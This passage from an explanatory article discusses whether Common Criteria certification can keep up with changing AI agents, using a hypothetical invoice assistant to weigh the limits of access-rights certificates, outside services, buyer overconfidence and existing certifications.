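Patel considers the most valuable remedy to be a command that shows whether a product is still in its tested configuration. For the invoice assistant, this command could compare current rights with the certified list every night. It would detect the extra mail folder, but it might miss a change in what an accounting role allows, because the role's name would stay the same.

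### Can a certificate keep up with an AI system?

If a product changes every week, the version being evaluated will be out of date before a months-long evaluation ends. In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Patel asks whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way now that agentic AI is developing. He mentions two alternatives but considers neither ready for use. A certification body could certify the process that produces new versions and test samples of them, or it could certify a small, stable core and let the rest change.

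The second option suits the invoice assistant well. Its core would be the runtime's checks, the kernel profile and the ten listed rights, which can stay the same while the vendor improves the model. A general-purpose agent is much harder to certify because its rights change with each request. A laboratory could test the upper limit on those rights and the mechanism that enforces it, but couldn't justify in advance each right the agent might receive.

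A new model can behave differently even if its access rights stay the same. It might misread more amounts or create hundreds of false drafts. The access certificate would still be correct that the assistant can't post entries or make payments, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the drafts, so the customer also needs a test of the model's performance. A new model may also make an old right unnecessary, so the removal tests need repeating.

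Outside services are harder to evaluate because the laboratory can't inspect the accounting provider's code, and the provider may change it at any time. Evaluators can use a test account to check which requests the service refuses, and the security target can state what the vendor assumes about the service. Evaluators may still miss a hidden effect, such as a rule that automatically pays small invoices. EUCC allows results to be reused when one certified product depends on another, but Patel points out that online services fit poorly into a system built around fixed versions. For these services, expiring tokens and advance notice of changes may help more than another laboratory test.

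A certificate may also make buyers overconfident. Patel cites a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated with a small hole in its case and a paperclip. He also criticises certificates for reducing a detailed evaluation to a single word, "certified". Buyers can find more in the supporting documents, and the 2025 regulation requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish each product's security target. For an AI system, the certificate itself should list the system's rights, the tested version and the changes that reopen the evaluation. Buyers would still have to compare the listed rights with those in their own installation.

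### Existing certificates

Neither Patel, Charnock and colleagues nor the ICCC programme names a published certificate for an AI system based on this kind of access evaluation. Products sold as AI do receive Common Criteria certificates. sec-certs, a research project that collects data on certified products, lists one for the security company Vectra AI's Vectra Platform, valid from February 2026 to February 2031. The entry gives the assurance level, EAL2, but doesn't indicate whether the evaluation covered the AI functions or their access rights.

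The AIUC-1 standard for agents is closer to this subject, but a buyer who wants the assurance described here would still need to see the agent's complete list of rights, the reason for each, and the results of attempts to exceed them.
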